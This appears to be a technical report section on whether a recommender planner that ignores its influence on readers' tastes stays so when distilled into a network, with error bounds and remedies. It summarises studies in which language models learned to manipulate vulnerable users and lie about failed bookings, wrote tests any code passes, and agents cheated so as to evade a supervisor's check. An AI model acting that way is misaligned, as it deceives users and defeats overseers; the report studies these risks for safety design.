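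They then ran the full loop in five training runs, and expert iteration produced stronger networks, faster, than REINFORCE, a standard trial-and-error method that started from the same network. In a longer run, they used only a policy network until they had about 550,000 labelled positions, then added value estimates and collected another 7.4 million moves. They took the value targets from games that the student played by itself, because playing enough games with the full search would have taken far more computation than they had. The value estimates clearly helped, and students from late in training comfortably beat the early teachers.

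Finally, they played the guided search against MoHex 1.0, then the latest public version of a program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. With 10,000 simulations each, the new program won 75.3% of games. It won 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many simulations, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move, over six times as long as the new program took. A stronger version of MoHex existed, but they could not test against it. The new program still planned every move, so these wins came from the search and the network together.

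Most of the computing time went on labels, because the search that produced them was orders of magnitude slower than the network. Labelling likewise accounts for 800 million of the billion evaluations in the break-even example.

### Distilling search into a language model

The student networks so far were each built for a single task. In September 2026, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues distilled game searches into general-purpose language models and tested whether the models improved at other tasks (*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*).

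They searched four board games: Connect4, Domineering, a simplified Othello, and Tic-Tac-Chess, in which players place queens and then move them to form a line. For each game they trained an expert by self-play with EfficientZero, a program that plans by tree search inside a learned model of the game. They then froze the expert and had it run 50 simulations at each decision. This setup is fairly close to the one this report covers, a fixed search that scores actions in a learned world model, though they removed no causal paths from the model.

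From each search they kept the chosen move, the main alternatives with their visit counts and estimated values, and the continuations the search explored. A program replayed these continuations under the real rules, discarded whatever was illegal, and described the rest in words. A typical explanation describes what the chosen move does to the board, may compare it with one alternative and one possible reply, and ends with the move. The visit counts and values help determine what the explanation includes but do not appear in it. Four fifths of the examples were explanations like this, and the rest asked factual questions about the board, such as which moves were legal. The three larger games supplied 5,000 examples each and Tic-Tac-Chess supplied 600.

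In the simpler of two training methods, the language model learned to reproduce the explanations word for word. In the other, called on-policy self-distillation, the model being trained, or student, saw only the board and wrote its own answer. A frozen copy read that answer along with the search's explanation and assigned probabilities to each next word, and training moved the student towards those probabilities. The second method was used for the same reason as DAgger. An explanation written from the expert's play covers the expert's situations, but a weaker student needs guidance on the sentences it actually writes.

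The largest gains were for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small four-billion-parameter model. The second method raised its average over six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6 and its win rate on 15 games outside the training set from 15% to 45% (one of the 15, Othello, is closely related to a training game). Reproducing the explanations word for word raised these only to 30.3 and 20%, and the share of legal moves fell from 65% to 35%. Adding rule variants to a separate set of training games, for the same number of training steps, raised the mathematics average to 39.2, which again suggests that the range of situations matters.

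It is less clear how much of these gains comes from the search. As a control, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the second method with moves from a simple rule-following program that did no searching. The resulting model scored 33.9 in mathematics and won 35% of its games, which accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics and 20 of the 30 points gained in games. The search added the rest, but each setting was run with only one random seed, so it is hard to know how reliable that remainder is.

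The gains also depended on the student. One model with eight billion parameters raised its mathematics average from 48.3 to 51.4 with its step-by-step reasoning mode off, but only from 74.9 to 75.0 with it on. Llama-3.1-8B, from another developer, fell from 19.5 to 19.2 on the mathematics average, and its game results were the same whether or not its teacher had searched.

The finished model plays without searching and receives no search information. Molfetta and colleagues did not use it to guide the experts, so there was only one round of distillation and the experts did not get stronger.

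## When a copied policy still ignores its influence

An engineer can check a planner's diagram for the missing arrow that shows it ignores its influence. That check doesn't work on a distilled network, which has only weights and learned from labels that record what the planner chose but not why. "Still ignores its influence" could mean at least four things for such a network, so we have to decide what would count before asking whether it does.

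### Four meanings of survival

*Training agreement* means that the network agrees with the planner in the situations it trained on, which the training loss measures directly. *Agreement on new situations* means that the network agrees with the planner in situations it did not train on. *Insensitivity* means that the network's choices stay the same when only the amount of available influence changes. *Internal omission* means that the network's computation leaves out the protected path, so no predicted effect on the reader's tastes contributes to the choice.

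Training agreement does not imply any of the others. Suppose every reader in the training data has settled tastes, so tomorrow's click has probability 0.5 after either headline A or headline B. The planner shows all of them A. One student learns to score headlines with tastes held fixed, and another learns to score them by their true totals, including influence. For these readers, both students score A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, so both match the planner every time. If B would shift a new reader's tastes, giving B a true total of 1.3, the first student still shows that reader A, while the second shows B.

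Testing on new readers doesn't expose the second student if those readers also have settled tastes. If a developer sets aside a tenth of the data for testing, this student will get all of it right.

A network can also be insensitive to people's suggestibility without agreeing with the planner. One that shows B to everybody is insensitive in this way, but it is a very poor copy and shifts many people's tastes. Even a faithful copy may shift some tastes as a side effect, just as the planner does.

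Internal omission is the hardest to establish. A network could compute B's true total of 1.3 and then subtract the 0.4 that comes from the change in tastes. If it did this correctly for every possible reader, it would always make the same choices as the planner. But the influence would still be part of the calculation, and a small change to the weights could weaken the subtraction and let the influence affect the network's choices. In the planner, by contrast, fixed code discards the prediction.

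### The suggestibility test

A developer can test whether a policy is insensitive to its influence without looking inside the network. The developer adds to the input a profile of the reader's suggestibility, measured as the probability q that the reader will click tomorrow after seeing B today. B's true total is then 0.4 + q, while A's is still 1.0. A policy that uses its influence will switch to B once q exceeds 0.6. The blind planner holds tastes fixed, so it scores B at 0.9 for every q.

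| Click probability tomorrow after B (q) | True total for B | Blind planner shows | Influence-using policy shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | A | A |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | A | A |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | A | either |
| 0.70 | 1.10 | A | B |
| 0.90 | 1.30 | A | B |

To run the test, the developer copies a real input several times, changes only the profile in each copy, and gives every copy to both the planner and the student. If the planner's answer changes, either the profile contains something the planner is allowed to use or the designer has overlooked a path from the profile to the answer. If only the student's answer changes, the student is responding to something the planner ignores.

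Everitt and colleagues give a formal basis for this. An agent has an *observation incentive* for a variable if the best policy with access to the variable does strictly better than the best policy without it. In their example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve somebody's fitness. It can't observe how active the person is, so a step count is useful, but an estimate of walking distance calculated only from the step count adds nothing. They call such an observation *nonrequisite*, meaning that an optimal decision need not depend on it. In the cut model of the two-headline problem, the suggestibility profile is nonrequisite because it only helps to predict an effect that the model leaves out. In the full model, the profile determines whether B beats A.

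The fitness example also shows how the test could mislead. If the system lost its step count, it could use the walking estimate as a substitute. Similarly, if the planner can see a reader's present tastes but the student can't, the student might use the profile to guess them, and so respond to the profile without exploiting anyone. The pattern of the response helps to distinguish the two cases, because a policy that uses its influence moves towards B as q rises. In this example, it switches at q = 0.6.

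The profile must also describe how far a reader's tastes could move, rather than where they are now, because a blind planner does respond to tastes that have already changed. If a reader already likes B's kind of story and would click on it today with probability 0.7, the planner shows B, and so should a good copy. Other inputs can also reveal suggestibility. A browsing history may show how quickly a reader's tastes moved after earlier headlines, so a developer who edits only the profile may leave the more informative clue in place.

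### The argument for survival

The case for expecting a copy to be blind is short:

1. The planner's choices are blind.
2. The student reproduces the planner's choices.
3. Blindness is a matter of which choices a policy makes.
4. So the student is blind.

The conclusion follows if "choices" covers the same situations throughout.

The easiest premise to accept is that the planner's choices are blind, because the planner scores every action in the cut model. The premise would be false if the designer's diagram left out a path through the browsing history. A search that runs too few simulations may also pick the wrong headline, but it still compares scores from the cut model, so there is no reason to expect its mistakes to depend on how suggestible the reader is.

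The argument assumes that the student reproduces those choices, but no student does so perfectly. Theorists have spent about fifteen years studying how much the errors reduce performance.

### The error bounds

Over a task of T steps, plain cloning can raise the total cost above the teacher's by as much as T²ε, and DAgger by about uTε. Here ε is the student's error rate, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) presents the same contrast between quadratic and linear growth for agents built on language models.

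Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the quadratic growth does occur. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time, basing each prediction on the previous item. Its error rate is ε when the previous item is correct. Once it relies on its own output, an error carries forward until another error cancels it. With ε at 1%, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes over 100 steps, compared with one if the errors were independent.

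DAgger's linear term comes from an argument that starts with the teacher making all T decisions and lets the student take over one more step at a time. Each handover matters only if the two would choose differently at that step, which happens with average probability ε, and it then worsens the result by at most u. Adding up the T handovers gives uTε. The guarantee requires enough rounds of labelling and a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't generally have.

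The bounds hold for any per-step cost between 0 and 1, so a developer could measure influence by setting the cost to 1 for each day that a reader spends with tastes that B has shifted. If the student shows B on the first day and the shift lasts, handing control back to the planner doesn't undo it, because the planner's score has no term for restoring tastes. One mistake can then add nearly T to the total cost, so u is close to T and DAgger's bound is no better than plain cloning's. Over 100 days, an error rate of 1% gives a bound of 100 days of shifted tastes, which is already the maximum possible. To get the bound down to one day, the developer would need an error rate of 0.01%.

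Stating the bound in terms of missed clicks would hide the problem. A student that shows B to suggestible readers gets 1.3 clicks where the planner gets 1.0, so it easily satisfies the bound.

### When the bounds get better or worse

Learning from a fixed set of examples need not lead to quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed students that minimise the logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss with a single right answer. Instead of counting errors step by step, they bounded how far the student's whole runs could differ from the teacher's. For a teacher that always makes the same choice in the same situation, the expected shortfall is at most about

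R · log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest possible total payoff, |Π| is the number of policies that the student could have learned, and n is the number of complete runs in the data. The length of the task doesn't appear. If every step can pay up to 1, then R equals T and the growth is linear.

The older analysis had an extra factor of T. With a million possible policies and 10,000 runs of 100 steps, each with a reward of up to 1 per step, the older bound is 13.8 and the newer one is 0.14, ignoring constants. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, Foster and colleagues found that performance did not worsen as the task got longer, with the total reward kept on a fixed scale.

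Their main result assumes that the student could have learned the teacher's policy. This is doubtful for a distilled planner, since a single-pass network may not be able to represent a search. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied a related mismatch in simulated bodies that had to walk or run. The teacher saw the full state, while the student usually saw only the last three observations. As they lengthened the task from 50 to 450 steps, the cloned student's shortfall grew strongly, even after they adjusted for the scale of the reward, and the DAgger student's grew less. They suggest that the mismatch may be a more fundamental cause of this growth than a shortage of data.

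More data may not fix such a mismatch. Song and colleagues found that giving DAgger students a longer history didn't help when the simulated world was random. They got better students by training the teacher with extra noise in its movements, so that it acted similarly in similar situations. A news site could easily create this kind of mismatch if its planner used a detailed estimate of each reader's tastes while the student saw only recent clicks.

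Random mistakes by the teacher can be much more damaging. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a teacher that follows its intended policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks an action from some noise distribution. The student sees only the noisy choices but has to match the score of the intended policy. If the student learns only from recorded runs, the data it needs grows in proportion to (1 − η)⁻⁽ᵀ⁺²⁾, where T is the number of steps. With η at 10% and T at 100, this factor is about 46,000. If the student can instead ask the noisy teacher what to do in situations the student itself reaches, the factor is (1 − η)⁻², or 1.23, although in general the data needed still grows with the square of T.

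They tested their version of on-policy distillation on sums of 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems. It did about as well as the alternatives when the teacher was clean and clearly better when the teacher was noisy. A planner that relies on random simulations is a similarly noisy teacher, which is one more reason to have it label the situations the student itself reaches.

These results all concern the student's performance. If the teacher's noise is unrelated to suggestibility, it makes the student perform worse but doesn't make it more likely to use its influence.

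### Errors that fall on the wrong readers

Suppose one reader in a thousand is highly suggestible. One student shows B to exactly those readers and A to everybody else. Another makes the same number of mistakes but spreads them at random over all readers. Both have an error rate of 0.1%. On a site that makes ten million decisions a day, the first student shows B to suggestible readers 10,000 times a day, and the second does so about ten times.

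If a kind of situation makes up a fraction p of all decisions and the overall error rate is ε, the error rate within that kind can be as high as ε/p, or 1 if ε is larger than p. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% among the suggestible readers, the developer would need an overall rate of 0.001%. Testing the student on those readers directly is much easier. If it makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen suggestible readers, the developer can be about 95% confident that its error rate among them is below 1%. A random sample of the public would need about 300,000 people to include that many suggestible readers.

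Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should worry people much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. People mostly keep devastating events below a 1% chance, so if the teacher almost never causes an event, it may have very good reason to avoid it. An average error rate treats the two rises almost equally because each is about one percentage point.

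Their imitator keeps several candidate models of the teacher and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates gives it. If one candidate gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks the teacher to choose. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, events that would have been very unlikely under the teacher stay unlikely under the imitator, although the bound tightens only slowly as the event gets rarer. They simulated an assistant to a travel agent whose clients leave if the restaurant recommendations don't suit them. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run and no client left.

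A developer would want this kind of guarantee for suggestible readers, but it has two conditions. The true teacher must be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The developer must also keep the planner available, because the imitator continues to query it, though less and less often.

### Imitation doesn't reward influence

The best reason to expect the student to keep ignoring its influence is that pure imitation doesn't reward it for influencing anyone. The loss compares the student's output with the planner's label. If the student shows B to a suggestible reader and the reader clicks more tomorrow, the extra click never enters the loss, and if the planner has labelled that reader, the loss penalises the choice. Pure imitation therefore doesn't push the student's errors towards influence.

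A student that starts from random weights also lacks the information it would need to switch to B at 0.6. The switch depends on what a high value of q implies about tomorrow's clicks, and the planner's labels don't contain that information. The student might behave strangely on an unfamiliar profile, but its behavior would match the best way to exploit the reader only by coincidence.

A loss that judges each decision separately also doesn't reward the student for making later decisions easier to copy. *Open Problems in Myopia*, a post co-written by Evan Hubinger, describes a system that imitates a human and cares only about the present step, so it would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later. The post treats this as a desirable safety property in theory, because a human would take only safe actions, but adds that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe. That last claim seems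 too strong for the recommender, where a stray headline B does limited harm. It is much more reasonable where a single wrong action can be disastrous.

DAgger complicates this slightly because its stated goal is a low error rate in the situations that the student itself brings about. The student can achieve this either by copying better or by steering its readers into situations where copying is easy. Each round of training fits a fixed set of labels, so it doesn't reward steering. But at the end the developer keeps the version that did best on validation, and a version could win because it had made its readers more uniform. This selection is weak when there are only a few versions. The developer can also avoid it by picking one version at random and running it for the whole task, since Ross and colleagues note that their guarantee still holds for such a policy.

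### Many rules fit the same choices

The most serious objection is that the planner's blindness to its influence comes from the rule it follows rather than the choices it makes. Many other rules would have produced the same training labels.

For readers with settled tastes, the planner's choices between A and B fit at least four rules: score the headlines in the cut model, score them by their true totals, count only today's click, or always show A. Adding headline C, which has the subscription offer, rules out the last two, because the planner now shows C and those rules would still choose A. The true-total rule still fits, because C's true total is 1.1, the same as its score in the cut model. Only the planner's choice for suggestible readers rules it out, since the planner shows them C and the true-total rule would choose B.

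Farquhar and colleagues define deliberate influence in terms of incentives, partly so that the definition doesn't depend on how someone built the agent. By that definition, a network that made the planner's choices in every possible situation would ignore its influence just as the planner does, which supports the premise. But they determine an agent's incentives from the diagram for which its policy is optimal, and the same choices can be optimal for two diagrams. For readers with settled tastes, for example, choosing A over B is optimal whether or not an arrow runs from the headline to tastes. The choices the developer has seen therefore don't determine which diagram describes the student.

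The premise is sound if "choices" covers every situation the student could face, but agreement in training shows only that the student reproduces the planner's choices in the situations it trained on. The short argument works when those situations include many suggestible readers. Otherwise, the argument depends on the student having learned the right rule even though several rules fit the training data.

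Sometimes the labels also fit a rule that aims at influence. Farquhar and colleagues suppose that the content a user finds most interesting, given their current worldview, is also the content that would radicalise them. A blind planner would choose this content because it is interesting, but a student could match every label by learning to choose whatever radicalises people. The developer would notice only when the most interesting content and the radicalising content were different.

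The risk depends on what the student has already learned. For a small network trained from scratch, the true-total rule is one of many rules that fit the data, and the data don't favour it over the others. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about persuasion and what people click on. It may easily learn a rule that uses this knowledge, so developers can no longer rely on the student lacking the necessary information.

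Richer labels, such as the planner's probabilities instead of its single best choice, can rule out some of the rival rules. At a temperature of 0.1, the planner's scores for A and B give A a probability of 73%, whatever the profile shows. For a reader with q at 0.55, the true-total rule also favours A but gives it only 62%, so the training loss differs between the two rules even though both would show A. At a temperature of 0.01, which worked best for Atari, the planner gives A above 99.99% and the true-total rule gives it about 99.3%, so the difference almost disappears. For readers whose tastes B doesn't move at all, the two rules give identical probabilities at any temperature.

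A more direct remedy is to put suggestible readers in the training data. The developer can generate profiles across the whole range of q and have the planner choose a headline for each. A student that used the true totals would then get many labels wrong. This works for the forms of suggestibility the developer thought to include in the profile.

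## How real-world feedback can teach the network to use its influence

Pure imitation never rewards the student for changing a reader's tastes, but a developer who runs a news site will probably also train on real clicks, which are free to collect and measure what the developer wants more of. Those clicks include the extra 0.4 of a click that headline B gets tomorrow by shifting tastes today. The developer can add real clicks to training at several points, and at most of them the clicks reward influence even though the planner's code is unchanged.

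### Value targets

A planner that searches only one day ahead relies on a value network to estimate the returns after that day. *BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) describes standard expert iteration, in which the developer fits that network to the returns the agent actually received. This is fine in a board game, where the search and the real game follow the same rules. But the blind planner searches in a model that is designed to differ from the world its returns come from.

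Suppose the value network takes today's headline as input and predicts the chance of a click tomorrow. From real clicks, it learns 0.5 after headline A and 0.9 after headline B. The planner adds this prediction to its estimated chance of a click today, which is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. B scores 1.3 and A scores 1.0, so the planner shows B. An engineer who checked the diagram would still find no arrow from the headline to the reader's tastes, because the influence reaches the score through the value network's input. A student that copies this planner perfectly will also show B.

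The blind planner shows A to these readers, so it wouldn't produce any examples of B by itself. But in the Hex experiment, the value targets came from games that the student played alone, and a student could show B by mistake. On a site with ten million decisions a day, a student that wrongly shows B 1% of the time would produce 100,000 examples. Logs from an older recommender could also provide examples of B.

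The targets can also mix real clicks with the cut model's estimates. If a developer gives observed clicks a weight of w and the cut model's estimate a weight of 1 − w, the network learns a value of 0.5 + 0.4w for tomorrow after B. The planner switches to B once w exceeds 0.25.

The result also depends on how much information the network has about each reader. If B shifts the tastes of only one reader in a thousand, a network that can't tell readers apart learns 0.5004 after B, so the planner stays with A. A network given each reader's suggestibility profile learns 0.9 after B for the readers who are easiest to influence.

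If the developer hid the headline from the value network, the network couldn't credit headline C with its subscription offer, and the planner would go back to A, losing 0.1 clicks. It would be better to give the network the reader's subscription status and tastes, and have the planner set the tastes to their default value. This works for the two-day example if the developer can measure tastes and no other input, such as browsing history, reveals the headline. Over longer periods it can still fail, because real returns from subscribers include clicks that later headlines earned by shifting their tastes. The planner would then overvalue subscriptions as a way of getting more chances to influence people.

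Computing the value targets inside the cut model is a more reliable remedy. Real clicks still train the world model, but the developer simulates futures in it with tastes held at their default and trains the value network on the simulated returns. The value network then outputs 0.5 after B, and the planner scores B at 0.9.

The extra computation is modest. A million targets, each averaged over ten simulated four-day futures, take 40 million world-model steps, or 80 million if each future needs a default counterpart. If a step takes about as much computation as a network evaluation, the larger total is a tenth of the 800 million evaluations needed for the planner's labels in the earlier example.

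A larger drawback is that the value network's mistakes become harder to find. If the world model overrates subscriptions, training on observed returns would correct the value network directly, but training on simulated returns repeats the error until someone improves the world model. The network's forecast for readers who saw B is also 0.4 too low by design, and an engineer who corrects this by training on real clicks restores the influence.

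### Selection between copies

Developers usually train several versions of a network and keep the one that performs best. Suppose one copy of the planner always shows A and averages 1.00 clicks per reader over the two days. Another copy has learned to show B a tenth of the time, so it averages 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 1.03. A live comparison will favour the second copy. With about 4,400 readers for each copy, the difference reaches two standard errors. A site with ten million decisions a day serves that many readers in just over a minute, though it has to wait a day for the second click.

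Repetition makes this worse. Suppose each round produces new versions whose share of B is up to ten percentage points higher or lower than their parent's. If the developer always keeps the best version, the site can go from never showing B to always showing it in ten rounds.

Counting only same-day clicks doesn't solve the problem when readers stay with the same copy. On the first day, the second copy gets 0.49 clicks per reader, against 0.50 for the first. On the second day, its readers click with probability 0.54, against 0.50 for the first copy's readers, because it has already shifted some of their tastes.

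Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this effect directly in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives, for example by changing its readers. An incentive to cause such a change is *present* if the change would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learner would not learn to pursue it even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* otherwise. For a student that only imitates the blind planner, the incentive to show B is present but hidden.

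Their first test is a prediction problem with two random targets that both average zero. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. Always cooperating therefore averages 0, and always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to optimize only for the present round, so it ought to defect.

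Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended on both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward and the inner learning rule stayed the same. With large populations, learners often gave up present for future performance, and frequent replacement made this more common.

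Cooperation survived even when replacement happened after every round, which counts against the explanation that the outer loop compares learners over a longer period than any of them optimizes for. When five agents cooperate, each earns 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and selection replaces a second agent with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −0.5, the lowest of the five. Selection then replaces the original defector with a copy of the other one, so defection doesn't spread to the remaining three agents.

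Q-learning, a simple value-learning rule, could also go wrong without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs from a deliberately chosen starting condition, the agent ended up mostly cooperating. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its current cooperation tends to coincide with the good results of earlier cooperation and gets credit for them. A value network could make a similar mistake if an older recommender had shown B mainly to people who already liked that kind of story. The network would learn a high value for B even if B had never changed anyone's mind.

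The researchers also ran the simulated recommendation service that Farquhar and colleagues later used, in which 20 networks learned only to predict the next click and the outer loop favoured the most accurate. Over 20 trials, selection made the networks accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. When networks of equal accuracy were compared, selection increased this drift above 60% accuracy and reduced it below that level. The simulation assumes that people grow fonder of whatever they see, so it can't show how easily real users change, but it does show that selecting for accuracy can increase the change without anybody asking for it.

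### Repairing the comparison

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which repeatedly moves the learners between separate copies of the environment so that a learner rarely benefits from changes it has made. In the headline example, the developer would shuffle all the readers between the two copies overnight. Both copies then get 0.52 clicks per reader on the second day, because the readers whose tastes B has shifted are spread across both. The totals are 1.02 for the copy that always shows A and 1.01 for the other, so the comparison now correctly favours A.

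Context swapping nearly eliminated the problem in both of their tests, except that agents in small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the recommendation service. The separate user populations become less alike, and what suits one may not suit another. Farquhar and colleagues add that a learner eventually returns to an environment it has already changed, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. In their own runs, swapping slowed learning at first and preferences drifted less, but later it made the networks more accurate and preferences ended up drifting more.

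They instead choose which networks survive using the path-specific score, which holds preferences at a default. Basing the default on a recommender that picks at random gave marginally the best results. Users' loyalty to the service, which the researchers had not protected, changed about as much as before, as they wanted, because they considered it acceptable to earn loyalty with good recommendations.

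For the two copies of the headline planner, the corrected score is 1.00 for the copy that always shows A and 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 for the copy that shows B a tenth of the time, so the developer keeps the first. But a real site needs a model to estimate this score, and if the estimate is poor, the developer may discard the better network. This remedy therefore loses the advantage of a live comparison, which is that it doesn't depend on a model.

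A developer could instead compare copies on new readers and count only each reader's first click, which requires no model of tastes. But this would penalise headline C, whose benefit comes from tomorrow's subscription, so it would select against some long-term planning that the designers permit.

The same difficulty arises with chatbots. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that users of language-model systems change their behaviour in response to the system, perhaps more than users of recommenders can, and develops evaluation measures that include this adaptation. Such measures should reflect a system's total effect more accurately. They would be a poor way to choose between copies of a blind planner, because the total effect includes the influence the planner was supposed to ignore.

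### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A developer may also continue training the distilled student by reinforcement learning on real outcomes. Suppose imitation errors, which had no particular direction under distillation alone, lead the student to show B 1% of the time and A otherwise, so that it averages 1.003 clicks. A standard policy-gradient method makes an action more likely when it leads to a better result than average. Showing B yields 0.297 more clicks than the student's average, and showing A yields 0.003 fewer, on average. Training therefore amplifies the errors that produce B, until the student shows B every time.

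Developers often limit such training by penalising the network for moving away from its starting policy. With the usual penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(0.3/β). At β = 0.1, a network that started out choosing B 1% of the time ends up choosing it about 17% of the time. At β = 1 it ends at about 1.3%, but a penalty that strong also prevents most of the improvement on permitted paths.

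In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Because of its safety training, the model initially behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because they rated encouragement highly. In another scenario, it claimed that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

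The case closest to the headline example involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this scenario is unrealistic as a description of all users.

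But the scenario may only need to describe a few people. When only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy scenario rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave everyone else suitable answers. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Here the reward produced the worrying pattern of errors from the suggestibility example.

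The users were language models, and the conversations lasted only one or two steps. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. The starting model had learned from ordinary text and safety training, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly a copy of a blind planner would change. It does show that good behaviour at the start offers little protection once the reward favours something else. Mixing standard safety examples into the training, even as 75% of the data, did not help much.

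Another remedy is to stop crediting actions with later real outcomes, for example by counting only today's click. But headline C would then get no credit for its subscription offer.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep some of that foresight. The agent optimizes only its next step, and its reward for that step includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The forecast must not depend on what happened afterwards. If the cut model supplies the forecast for the recommender, C earns 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 and B earns 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, the same as the blind planner's scores.

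In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that almost any code could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with *MONA* had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers also found that the multi-step cheating could return when the overseer's approval depended on real outcomes, even though the agent still optimized only one step. Using real clicks in the value targets causes the same problem for the blind planner.

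The method has its own drawbacks. An agent trained this way won't learn an excellent strategy if the overseer can't see why it would work, and it still has an incentive to mislead whoever makes the forecast. The researchers don't recommend the method for present-day systems because they consider the risks it addresses still limited. The trade-off may be different for a recommender that already influences its readers.

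### Keeping only the successful runs

Some developers avoid reinforcement learning and instead train the student to imitate only its own best runs. The training loss can be identical to that of ordinary imitation, but the reward still affects what the student learns because it determines which runs become training examples.

Suppose the developer keeps a run only if the reader clicks on both days. If the two clicks are independent, the probability of two clicks is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a reader who sees A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for a reader who sees B. A run that shows B is 1.44 times as likely to be kept, and each round of filtering and retraining multiplies the odds of B by 1.44. A student that shows B 1% of the time will show it more than half the time after 13 rounds.

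If the student's input includes each reader's suggestibility, filtering also trains it to reserve B for suggestible readers. When a reader's probability of clicking tomorrow after B is q, the chance of two clicks is 0.4q, which exceeds 0.25 when q is above 0.625. Below that point, filtering makes B rarer. This threshold is close to the 0.6 that an ordinary planner would use.

If every run comes from the blind planner and the planner never shows B, the filter has no examples of B to keep. It can still change the mix of readers in the training data, but the labels still come from the planner. The danger comes from filtering runs from an imperfect student, or from any policy that experiments.

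Williams and colleagues used a closely related training method, which pushes the model towards conversations with good ratings and away from those with bad ones. They reported similar results from preliminary runs with a variant of expert iteration, and attributed the manipulation to the ratings rather than to the particular training method.

They also tried removing harmful examples by having another language model judge each conversation. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. With the filter, the booking assistant no longer lied about failed bookings, but it learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the therapy and politics scenarios, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that passed.

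A judge that looks for offensive content would have even less evidence against headline B, which may be a respectable story. The developer can instead choose which runs to keep by their success in the cut model. In that model, the probability of two clicks after B is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so each round multiplies the odds of B by 0.8. The developer can also keep whatever runs seem informative but replace the student's choices with the planner's, as in DAgger. Both options require the developer to maintain the planner or its model, and both give up the convenience of using real success to identify good examples.

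### The learning rule decides what the network ignores

In an experiment outside recommendation, Langlois and Everitt (2021, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*) studied agents whose chosen action is sometimes replaced by another, for example when a supervisor intervenes. They asked which learning methods produce agents that act as though nobody would ever intervene.

Q-learning does. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in situation s, and after each step it moves that estimate towards

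r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the weight on the future, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Taking the maximum assumes that the agent will be free to carry out its best next action, so interventions never lower the estimate.

A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of a particular next action instead of the maximum. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the policy would have chosen, so the agent still ignores interventions. With empirical Sarsa, which uses the action actually carried out, the agent accounts for later interventions but not for one on its present action. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, account for all interventions. They work much like the selection between copies of the recommender.

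The researchers compared the methods on a task that an agent can do in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task honestly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

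| Learning method | Where it chooses to work | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat and gets caught | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat and gets caught | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats successfully | 2.7 |

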